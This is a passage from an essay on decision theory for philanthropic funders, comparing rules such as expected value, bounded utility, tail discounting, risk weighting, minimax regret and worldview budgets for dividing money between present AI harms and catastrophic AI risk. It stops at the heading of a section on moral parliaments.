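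Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. He is unconvinced by arguments that humanity, like the first person, faces only a brief period of danger, but in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger.

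That is a large omission for a funder concerned with AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, argues that superintelligent AI is a transition that humanity either survives or doesn't, so the risk may not persist afterwards. Superintelligent AI may also be impossible to build. The critique adds that assuming a constant risk gives strange results over long periods. For example, the Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which would leave humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years.

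Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that the danger doesn't even have to be probably temporary. Take someone who gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 99% chance to the danger lasting indefinitely. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth:

0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.7 centuries

This is 17 times the value without the favourable case. One commenter objected that giving a long, safe future a real chance means thinking extinction extremely unlikely in some distant century, which seemed just as overconfident. He withdrew the objection after working out that the risk only has to fall in proportion to the number of centuries survived.

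In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad replied that people should argue extensively for such probabilities, not simply assume them. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the 1% needs evidence as much as any other figure. The case for it seems stronger for AI than for most dangers, since a transition can end.

Some of Thorstad's other criticisms concern the size of the future population. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises one: birth rates fall below replacement as countries grow rich, so there may be far fewer future people than advocates of catastrophe work assume. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the discussion that low fertility is unlikely to last, because families that keep having children will make up a growing share of the population.

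Funders who care mainly about people alive today can avoid most of this dispute. If only this century counts, removing a fraction f of the risk is worth f × r × v, which rises in proportion to the risk, as the running example assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Thorstad disputes the claim that this work has astronomical value, but a stakes ratio of 100 doesn't require value on that scale.

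## Limiting the influence of small probabilities of very large losses

People who count all future generations would consider a stakes ratio of 100 low. With a ratio of 100,000, the 0.1% group in the running example would give catastrophe work a weight of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 and allocate it $99 million of the $100 million, instead of $9 million. An adviser who put p at one in a million would allocate it $9 million at that ratio, and $99.9 million if the ratio were ten thousand times higher.

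Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the implication that any chance of a large enough gain, however small the chance, outweighs any certain good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research on running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of bringing vast numbers of blissful lives into existence. A donor who maximises expected value and counts every life equally has to choose the research if it could create enough lives, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

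### Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny

Nobody in the running example gives a probability anywhere near that small. The 0.1% group's estimate is one in a thousand, and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration ended with about the same estimate. People often act on smaller chances than that. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for the usual long-term future projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it would be naive to prioritise preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

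However, the chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than p. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a donor with $1,000 whose chance of making the difference between extinction and survival is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. They point out that the risk of extinction itself may be much larger than the donor's chance of preventing it.

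A funder with $100 million has better odds. If its catastrophe work removes a hundredth of the danger, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when p is 10% and 1 in 100,000 when p is 0.1%. If the work removes only a millionth of the danger, the odds fall to 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, respectively. Many people would hesitate to act on odds of one in a billion, but those odds are so low mostly because of pessimism about the research, not because of forecasts about AI. Fanaticism is therefore a problem mainly for funders who combine this pessimism with a very high stakes ratio.

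### Putting a ceiling on value

A funder can use bounded utility, a measure of value with a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. For an amount of good v, one such measure is:

u(v) = 20 × (1 − e^(−v/20))

Here e is about 2.718 and the ceiling is 20. The measure leaves small amounts almost unchanged and compresses large ones. The running example compares a prize of 1 from present-harm work with a prize of 100 from catastrophe work, so:

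u(1) = 0.975

u(100) = 19.87

new stakes ratio = 19.87 / 0.975 = 20.4

At the arithmetic pool of 5.05%, the ceiling lowers the weight of catastrophe work from 5.05 to 1.03 and its share of the budget from 83.5% to 50.7%. It also prevents fanaticism. Raising the larger prize from 100 to 100,000 now adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the catastrophe share.

The result depends heavily on the height of the ceiling:

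| Ceiling | Adjusted stakes ratio | Catastrophe share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 21.8% |
| 20 | 20.4 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 63.5 | 76.2% |
| 1,000 | 95.2 | 82.8% |
| None | 100 | 83.5% |

The ceiling of 20 is arbitrary, and a funder who already wanted to give a fifth or three-quarters of the money to research on catastrophic risk could choose a ceiling that justifies that share.

The size of the units also matters. If both bodies of work did ten times as much good, the prizes would be 10 and 1,000. The adjusted ratio would then be 2.5 and the catastrophe share 11%, although neither kind of work had improved relative to the other. Wilkinson accepts that a person's hundredth apple can be worth less than the first, but he finds it absurd to treat moral value itself this way, because he thinks another life is worth the same however many there already are.

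Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, with a ceiling, the value of an action can also depend on events it can't affect. To use invented figures, suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good, but in exactly the cases where it would succeed, a distant galaxy already contains 200 units. Those worlds are so close to the ceiling that the measure above ranks the project below a 0.1% chance of producing a single unit in an otherwise empty world. It seems strange that a funder should need to know about other galaxies to choose between grants.

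If the funder regards a catastrophe as a loss and not just a missed gain, it also needs a floor on the value it assigns to bad outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to accept than a ceiling, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would change nothing for the two groups in the running example, because 10% and 0.1% are both above it. Under the same threshold, an adviser who put p at one in a million would stop funding catastrophe work, however high the stakes ratio.

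A threshold can exclude a risk because someone has divided it into smaller ones. Suppose the 0.1% group lists twenty ways in which AI could cause the catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.005%. Each falls below the 0.01% threshold, so the group would spend nothing on them, but it would spend $9 million if it listed the same danger as a single risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this objection and adds that people who ignore improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

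Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. Twenty routes to the same disaster then count as one outcome. For a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, ignoring a tail of size t at each end means replacing p with:

(p − t) / (1 − 2t)

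This applies when p is between t and 1 − t. A t of 1% is high, but it makes the effect easy to see. The arithmetic pool's 5.05% becomes 4.1%, and catastrophe work still gets 81% of the budget. The geometric pool's 1.04% becomes 0.04%, and catastrophe work's share drops from 51% to 4%.

Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend tail discounting. Under this rule, no number of lives saved with a probability just below the threshold could outweigh a single life saved with a probability just above it. The rule also permits bets nearly as extreme as those it forbids. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the approach leads to either similarly fanatical choices or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

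A funder would also have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. Suppose a programme would remove a thousandth of a 10% risk. Its chance of preventing the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which just meets a threshold set at that level. If ten funders split the cost equally, each contribution has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If each funder compared that smaller probability with the threshold, all ten would refuse to pay, although any of them would have funded the whole programme alone.

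### Aversion to bad outcomes and to wasted effort

A risk-averse investor prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. A philanthropist can be averse to a bad outcome for the world, which favors funding work on catastrophic risk, or to having achieved nothing, which favors funding work on present harms.

Lara Buchak developed a theory of risk aversion called risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

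In Buchak's theory, the birdwatcher starts from an option's worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(q). Here q is the probability of doing at least that well, and R is a function describing her attitude to risk. Pettigrew considers R(q) = q^1.5 moderately risk-averse. This function turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.354, so the even chance of seeing 100 species is worth about as much to her as seeing 35 for certain.

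Suppose the funder applies this function to how well the world goes, using the arithmetic pool. The catastrophe is the worst result, and the probability of avoiding it is 94.95%. The catastrophe therefore gets a weight of:

1 − 0.9495^1.5 = 0.075

The funder acts as if p were 7.5% instead of 5.05%, which raises the catastrophe share from 83.5% to 88.2%. Catastrophe work is like insurance in this case because it does the most good in the worst scenarios.

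Now suppose the funder applies the same function to the difference its own money makes. The worst result is that no catastrophe was coming and the catastrophe grants achieved nothing. The 5.05% is now the probability of the better result, and its weight is:

0.0505^1.5 = 0.0113

The catastrophe share falls to 53.2%, assuming the work is certain to help if the danger is real. If the work had only a 1% chance of helping but would do a hundred times as much good if it succeeded, its expected value would be the same. But its probability of making a difference would be about 0.05%, and the catastrophe share would fall to about 10%.

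Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with wanting the world to go well. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world contains 10 units of good or none. One grant would add 10 units either way, leaving the world with 20 or 10. Another would add 25 units if the world has none and nothing if it has 10, leaving it with 25 or 10. The second grant is better for the world, because both grants have an even chance of leaving it with 10 units, but the second otherwise leaves it with 25 rather than 20. A funder averse to making no difference may still choose the first, because the second has an even chance of adding nothing.

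Several funders who share this attitude can get a worse combined result than they could have. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project, which certainly saves two lives but also does some minor harm, and a risky project, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives, as many as two safe projects would save, and they do no harm. But each of them prefers the safe project. Grants to prepare for slow AI progress and grants to prepare for fast progress are a little like this, since one kind will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

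Aversion to bad outcomes can even favor hastening human extinction. Pettigrew considers a donor who can raise humanity's chance of surviving. He assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a long, happy future and 1 in 10 million to a long, miserable one that is as bad as the other is good. In an expected value calculation, the happy future counts a hundred times as much. With R(q) = q^1.5, its weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises to 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so under this rule, the donor should hasten extinction instead.

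Pettigrew expects many people to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions behind the calculation, but he takes no position himself. The calculation would matter to a funder who thinks AI could cause lasting misery, for example through a permanent tyranny. If averse to bad outcomes, such a funder would favour work against tyranny over work that only prevents extinction.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, rejects risk aversion in moral choices. He argues that anyone who considers a choice as part of a whole series of decisions would want to maximise expected value every time, unless they were extremely risk-averse. His argument is convincing for a malaria charity, whose good and bad luck will roughly even out, but less convincing for catastrophe grants, which mostly succeed or fail together.

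### Minimising the largest possible regret

A funder that doesn't trust any single value of p can use minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a budget achieves and what the best budget for the true value of p would have achieved. The funder then chooses the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let s be the share that goes to catastrophe work. If p is 10%, the best share is 91%, and if p is 0.1%, it is 9%. With logarithms to base 2 and the whole budget counted as 1, the best totals are −4.834 and −0.483. (They are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative, but only the differences matter.) The regrets are:

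regret at 10% = −4.834 − log(1 − s) − 10 log s

regret at 0.1% = −0.483 − log(1 − s) − 0.1 log s

Between the two best shares, raising s lowers the regret at 10% and increases the regret at 0.1%, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting them equal cancels log(1 − s) and leaves:

9.9 log s = −4.351

log s = −0.4395, so s = 0.74

Catastrophe work gets $74 million. In the table, one unit of regret is the good done by doubling the spending on present-harm work.

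| Catastrophe share | Regret if p is 10% | Regret if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 29.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 74% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 91% | 0 | 3.0 |

The share is well above half because the loss from neglecting a real danger is about ten times the loss from preparing for one that turns out to be remote.

The economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret for planners who don't know which policy is best. A planner who chooses policy A risks having missed a better policy B, and the other way round, so splitting the money balances the two possible errors. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives his formula for two options without diminishing returns. If a dollar of present-harm work does 1 unit of good and a dollar of catastrophe work does between 0.1 and 10, the catastrophe share is:

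(10 − 1) / [(10 − 1) + (1 − 0.1)] = 91%

Maximising expected value would put all the money into one body of work here. Maximin would too, choosing present-harm work because it considers only the worst case. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites Manski's proof that minimax regret always mixes two options when it is uncertain which is better. But the benefit of mixing can be small. Here, it reduces the largest possible regret from 0.9 units per dollar, with everything in catastrophe work, to 0.82.

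Minimax regret doesn't require a probability for each scenario, but somebody has to choose the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that this choice may be as arbitrary as the probabilities it replaces. In the running example, reducing the lowest probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to one in a million lowers the share of funding for catastrophic risk only from 74% to 72%, while raising the highest probability from 10% to 20% increases that share from 74% to 83%. The most alarmed adviser therefore has far more influence than the least alarmed one.

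Regret also depends on options that nobody chooses. Suppose that three grants would do the following amounts of good (again invented):

| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 2 |
| Grant B | 6 | 5 |
| Grant C | 0 | 9 |

If only A and B are available, the largest regret is 3 for A and 4 for B, so the funder chooses A. Adding C raises the best possible result under fast progress to 9. The largest regret is now 7 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, so the funder switches to B. A staff member who wanted B could cause this switch by proposing C. Anderson and Zachary mention that the process can be gamed this way.

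Minimax regret is a way to choose without knowing p, but it does not protect against fanaticism. With a stakes ratio of 100,000, it would assign more than 99.9% of the budget to catastrophe work.

### Why every escape has a price

Beckstead and Thomas begin their argument with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 0.998, and so on. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the person will almost certainly die that night because the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

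Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
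- **Non-transitivity:** one option can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Bounded utility and tail discounting are timid, while expected value without a ceiling is reckless. Buchak's theory is also reckless unless utility has a ceiling, because a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in the weight on its probability. With a stakes ratio of 100,000 and R(q) = q^1.5, even the 0.1% group, though averse to making no difference, would give catastrophe work 76% of the budget.

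Another problem with recklessness is that, on some very weak assumptions, someone who is reckless about years of happy life must prefer any chance of living forever, however small, to any finite number of years for certain. But timidity can also favor acting on very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the upper limit on value that a timid theory sets, so further improvements add little. The theory may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real to one that helps everyone if it isn't.

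Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He admits that some people will find it easier to refuse one of the devil's exchanges than to accept them all, so he also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a dilemma. Either their ranking of two gambles can change when all the prizes grow in the same proportion, as happened above with bounded utility, or there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that an enormous prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

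He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is good evidence against dismissing a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe as negligible. It is much weaker evidence for acting on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which people may be right to neglect.

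The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational when the values become huge. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position with incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Either view would let a funder refuse the positronium research while still using expected value for probabilities of 10% or 0.1%, but the funder would have to judge for itself when the stakes become too large for the calculation.

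A funder that is unsure whether to accept fanaticism might average over moral theories, as MacAskill and colleagues do by default. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any credence at all in a reckless theory would then make the funder reckless too. The funder can avoid this by giving each view a separate budget, so that enormous numbers in one view don't reduce the money available to the others.

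## Giving each worldview its own budget

In worldview diversification, a funder gives each worldview it finds plausible a budget, and staff spend that budget by the worldview's own standard. Karnofsky argued for this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) but did not say how large the budgets should be. He described a tentative procedure for setting their size in a 2018 update on how Open Philanthropy chose between causes.

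Staff begin by listing the worldviews, of which there were three main ones in 2018. Under the long-termist worldview, a grant's value depended on how much it improved civilisation's long-run prospects. Under the two near-termist worldviews, it depended on the benefits within roughly the next 50 years, either to people and animals or to people only.

Staff then weigh the worldviews, for instance by the probability that they would endorse each one after long reflection, and give extra money to any worldview with more at stake. Suppose the funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, whose grants would do 1,000 times as much good if it were right. Dividing the money by credence alone would give the second worldview a fifth, while an expected-value calculation would favour it by 250 to 1. Open Philanthropy expected to settle on a split between these two, but had no formula for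 choosing it.

Deals between the worldviews can then move money again, and the funder may set some aside for practical reasons, such as keeping good scientific advisers. Specialists choose the grants within each budget, and each budget has its own test for whether to spend now or save.

Coefficient Giving's current approach draws on Karnofsky's 2016 article and divides money among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. The organisation generally sets each share by how credible it finds the worldview overall. It admits that it has no precise formula and that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. Karnofsky didn't recommend the method to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

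### Reasons for not using a single scale

The 2018 update gave four reasons against the obvious alternative, which is to score every grant in one unit and fund the best. The most philosophical reason is that there may be no common unit. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 90% chance to the view that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a human on average, which is enough to justify spending a great deal on chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and chickens get almost nothing. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

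The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two moral views about future generations, one implying a stakes ratio of 1,000 and the other a ratio of 10. The average is 505. If the funder instead measures the value of present-harm work in units of catastrophe work, the ratios are 1/1,000 and 1/10. Their average is 0.0505, which corresponds to a stakes ratio of 19.8. At the arithmetic pool of 5.05%, catastrophe work gets 96% of the budget under the first calculation and 50% under the second.

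Comparing all causes on a single scale may also assume what is in dispute. Some people favour near-term causes because they distrust calculations built on guesses about the distant future. A funder that multiplies the probability that they are wrong by the number of future people has already adopted the method they object to. A budget share is also a guess, but an error in it can't be multiplied by trillions of future people.

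The third, practical reason is that a funder that followed one scale would probably bet everything on one small field. If it chose long-term causes, it might never see any results to learn from. Suppose ten causes each have an independent 20% chance of a major success. A funder that supports all ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one, while a funder that supports one has a 20% chance and, if it fails, can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. This argument is weaker when there are only two bodies of work to fund.

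Finally, using a single scale can lead a funder to turn down what Karnofsky called "outlier opportunities". In his example, a funder has $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free hens and GiveWell's top charities, and values a year of a chicken's life at 0.5% of a year of a human's. The funder then discovers a promising rare-disease treatment that nobody else will pay for.

| Use of $1 million | Years of life improved | Value in human years |
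|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 1 billion (chickens) | 5 million |
| GiveWell's top charities | 2,000 (humans) | 2,000 |
| Rare-disease treatment | 2 million (humans) | 2 million |

On this scale the treatment is a thousand times as good as the usual human charities but only 40% as good as the hen campaigns, so the funder should refuse it. Yet funding it would mean giving up just 1% of the hen work, and by the human-centred standard it would do ten times as much good as spending all $100 million on the usual charities. Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it, on the principle that a funder should accept a modest, ordinary loss as judged by one plausible worldview for a huge and unusual gain as judged by another.

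He conceded that it is unclear how to apply this principle. The first money spent in any field might qualify as an outlier, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants, but then almost every cause could count as one. In AI, the principle would most clearly protect funding for cheap fixes to large present harms, such as a lawsuit over software that wrongly cuts off many people's benefits, even at a funder that thinks work on catastrophic risk is far better on average.

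### Fairness agreements

Karnofsky also asked what people with different values would agree to before they knew how much money each would have. They might well agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest should give some of it to the others' causes. Suppose ten people each favour a different cause, and one person, chosen by lot, will receive $100 million. Say that $10 million does 1 unit of good for a cause and $100 million does 2. Without an agreement, each person expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree to share equally, each cause gets 1 unit for certain. All ten would therefore agree to share before the draw, even though the winner would then do half as much good for their own cause.

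The 2018 update applied this idea to risk. The long-termist and near-termist sides could agree to increase long-termist budgets if the chance of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years seems to rise above some threshold, and to increase near-termist budgets if it seems to fall below a lower one.

Both sides can gain from such a deal. In the running example, suppose each side starts with $50 million and both think the risk is equally likely to turn out to be 10% or 0.1%. They agree that catastrophe work will get $60 million if the risk turns out to be 10% and $30 million if it turns out to be 0.1%. The table shows how much more or less good each body of work does than under fixed budgets.

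| | Present-harm work | Catastrophe work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is 10% | log₂(40/50) = −0.32 | 10 × log₂(60/50) = +2.63 |
| Risk is 0.1% | log₂(70/50) = +0.49 | 0.1 × log₂(30/50) = −0.07 |
| Average | +0.08 | +1.28 |

Catastrophe work gives up money when the money matters little to it, and present-harm work gets $55 million on average instead of $50 million.

The deal requires someone to estimate the risk. Half the advisers would report that it had crossed the upper threshold and half that it was below the lower one, and staff on the catastrophe programme would have a financial reason to side with the first group. The deal could instead depend on something observable, such as an independent finding that AI systems have dangerous abilities. However, the participants in the 2023 collaboration expected such a finding to close very little of the gap between them. The two sides could still bet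 on the finding, but the bet would be settled by a test result rather than the level of risk.

Open Philanthropy also considered enforcing agreements that the two sides never made but would have accepted in advance. Under such an agreement, the long-termist budget grows if a risk turns out to be larger than a reasonable person would have expected before looking into it. Karnofsky called this a "fairness agreement" and thought it would favour long-termist work, partly because of what his organisation believed about advanced AI. However, the result depends on the starting expectation, so an adviser who would have guessed a 5% risk and now believes it is 1% should move money out of the long-termist budget.

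### An equal split at any stakes

The simplest version gives present-harm work and catastrophe work $50 million each, whether the stakes ratio is 1, 100 or 100,000. Allocating by expected value, using the arithmetic pool of the experts' probabilities, would give catastrophe work 4.8%, 83.5% and 99.98% of the budget respectively.

A funder that fears fanaticism will like this approach because nobody can take over the budget by arguing for a larger number. But the split would also stay the same if new research showed that catastrophe work was a hundred times as effective as everyone had thought, or completely useless. At a ratio of 100, a funder that accepts the arithmetic pool gives up about 2.1 units of good by splitting its budget equally, slightly more than it would gain by quadrupling its spending on present harms.

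Budgets in proportion to credence have the same weakness. Lloyd's theory gives each moral view a share equal to one's credence in it. He considers a case in which one view's stakes become a hundred times as large. The view's share doesn't change, although many people would think it should. His preferred reply is that the strength of moral reasons can be compared only within a theory, so "a hundred times as large" has no meaning across theories. That reply doesn't apply to the running example, because everyone there accepts the same stakes ratio.

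Taking account of the value at stake restores some sensitivity. Karnofsky suggested that a funder unsure whether two worldviews share a unit could give some weight to each possibility. With equal weights, catastrophe work gets the average of 83.5% and 50%, or about 67%. The share for catastrophe work can't exceed 75%, however high the stakes ratio. This seems better than an equal split for a funder with such doubt, though the funder also has to guess the weights.

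### Trading between budgets

The objection that fixed annual budgets leave possible gains unused applies here too. The researcher Nuño Sempere makes this objection precise in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* by working out what a funder's grants imply about how it values two causes. The table measures the two bodies of work in different units. The first year's figures are his, and the second year's are invented.

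| What $1 million achieves | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last present-harm grant funded | 10 | 4 |
| Next present-harm grant, not funded | 5 | 3 |
| Last catastrophe grant funded | 3 | 8 |
| Next catastrophe grant, not funded | 2 | 6 |

In the first year, the funder chose 10 units of present-harm work over 2 of catastrophe work, and 3 units of catastrophe work over 5 of present-harm work. It therefore acted as if one present-harm unit were worth between 0.2 and 0.6 catastrophe units. By the same reasoning, its choices in the second year imply that one present-harm unit was worth between 1.5 and about 2.7 catastrophe units, even though its values had stayed the same and only the quality of the proposals had changed.

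The two programmes could trade. In the first year, $1 million moves to present-harm work, which gains 5 units while catastrophe work loses 3. In the second year $1 million moves back, so present-harm work loses 4 units and catastrophe work gains 6. Over the two years:

present-harm work: 5 − 4 = +1

catastrophe work: 6 − 3 = +3

Trading would fix the flaw, but Sempere calls the resulting exchange rates "dangling" because they would depend on which side bargained harder. He suspects that most funders would do better to decide how much they value each outcome and then equalise marginal returns. He also finds the outlier principle inelegant, since a funder with consistent values would already know which exceptions to make. But he admits that methods for estimating relative value are very rudimentary for long-term causes, so an explicit exchange rate would also depend on weak estimates.

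A better reply is that the programmes don't need each other to move money between years. If present-harm staff could spend $1 million of next year's budget now, and catastrophe staff could save $1 million until next year, both would get the same gains. The problem is therefore fixed annual sums rather than separate budgets, and the 2018 procedure already let each budget save. A foundation with an endowment can also allow borrowing, but it needs to set a limit. Otherwise, staff who grow more alarmed about AI every year could keep borrowing against calmer years that never come, and eventually use up money that was meant to be protected from them in case their worldview was wrong.

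### Whether these are the right worldviews

In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), Chappell supports diversifying across worldviews but thinks the categories effective altruism (EA) usually uses are badly chosen. He has little doubt that animals and future people matter, so he sees little reason to set aside money for a worldview that counts only humans living now. Someone who cared about all near-term suffering might have to put shrimp ahead of poor people. He thinks the best case for global health is instead that healthy people go on to do useful things, a benefit that is reliable even if nobody can trace it all.

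He would replace the categories with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in what humanity can do, and long shots with very high stakes. Choosing among them depends largely on how much to trust explicit expected-value estimates and how much good a human life does beyond the suffering it avoids. Care for the dying would then compete with animal welfare for funding, because it relieves suffering without adding much to anyone's abilities.

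Critics replied that this would change global health work more than Chappell admitted. A funder that wanted to increase human capacity might turn away from people in extreme poverty, or pay for higher birth rates as well as lower infant mortality. Others said he had left out the main reason people fund health charities, which is that they value saving lives for its own sake. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the money would probably still go there, and that he cared more about which worldviews were justified than about preserving current grants.

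The usual categories fit AI badly as well. A near-termist budget doesn't guarantee anything for present-harm work, since a 10% chance that everyone dies within a few decades is a near-term concern. Jones's calculation supports spending on catastrophic risk without counting future generations. In a budget for global health and wellbeing, work on biased algorithms would have to compete with malaria nets and might well lose. A funder that wants to protect present-harm work on AI has to give that work its own budget, which means dividing money by cause rather than by worldview.

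Chappell's question about explicit estimates comes closer to the real dispute, since the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted long arguments. But "long shot" describes the chance that a given grant prevents the catastrophe, which may be small even when the danger is large. It is a poor name for the danger itself, which half the advisers put at one in ten.

### How many worldviews to count

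If each worldview gets an equal budget, the amount each cause receives depends on how finely the funder divides the worldviews. Open Philanthropy distinguishes between near and long term, and between counting animals and counting only people, which produces four combinations. Equal shares would give the two long-termist ones half the money. Karnofsky thought these two would lead to nearly the same grants and could be treated as one, which would reduce their joint share to a third. In the running example, a staff member who listed privacy, bias and job losses as three separate worldviews, but catastrophe as only one, would cut catastrophe work from $50 million to $25 million.

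This problem is worse for some other rules for moral uncertainty. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* discusses the rule of acting on the theory one finds most credible. Someone with 60% credence in consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 40% in a rival theory would follow consequentialism. If they then notice that consequentialism comes in two versions and give each 30%, they would have to follow the rival instead.

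Budgets proportional to credence avoid this in principle. If a worldview with 50% credence splits into two with 25% each, their joint budget stays the same. In practice, people's credences may depend partly on which worldviews are listed, much as the investors in Lloyd's example spread their savings over whatever funds their provider offered. A funder can check for this by asking half its staff to assign credences to a short list of worldviews and the other half to a longer one. Minimum budgets create a similar problem even when the credences are right, because each new worldview would get its own minimum.

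### Advisers who differ only on a probability

Most of the reasons for separate budgets are weaker when everyone shares the same values. The advisers in the running example already have a common unit, so the funder can calculate how much value an equal split would give up. The difference that Kaczmarek and colleagues stress most, between moral and factual uncertainty, doesn't help the case for an equal split.

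Lloyd notes that over many rolls of a die, maximising expected value almost certainly beats any other policy. This argument fails for moral theories, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of the same kind, so the errors never even out. The disagreement about AI is similar, because if the 0.1% group is right, it is right about every grant the funder makes to reduce catastrophic risk.

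A funder that still wants separate budgets could give one to each group of experts instead of one to each body of work. Each group would divide its $50 million as it thought best. The table shows the share of the full $100 million that would go to catastrophe work.

| Stakes ratio | A budget for each body of work | A budget for each group of experts | Expected value at the arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
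| 10 | 50% | 25.5% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 74.5% | 98.1% |

Giving each group of experts its own budget lets the split respond to the stakes while keeping either group from controlling more than half the money. The figures assume that each group ignores the other's spending. At a ratio of 1,000, the 0.1% group wants an equal split overall. If it saw the other group putting almost $50 million into catastrophe work, it would spend nearly all its own money on present harms, and catastrophe work's share of the total would return to about 50%.

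These budgets can also respond to evidence. If the worrying test result from the discussion of pooling arrived, each group would revise its probability. The funder could also raise the 10% group's share from 50% to 65%, because that group had considered the result more likely. At a stakes ratio of 100, with each group again ignoring the other, funding for catastrophe work would rise from $50 million to about $81 million. With a fixed budget for each body of work, it would stay at $50 million.

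## Settling the split by a moral parliament or by bargaining

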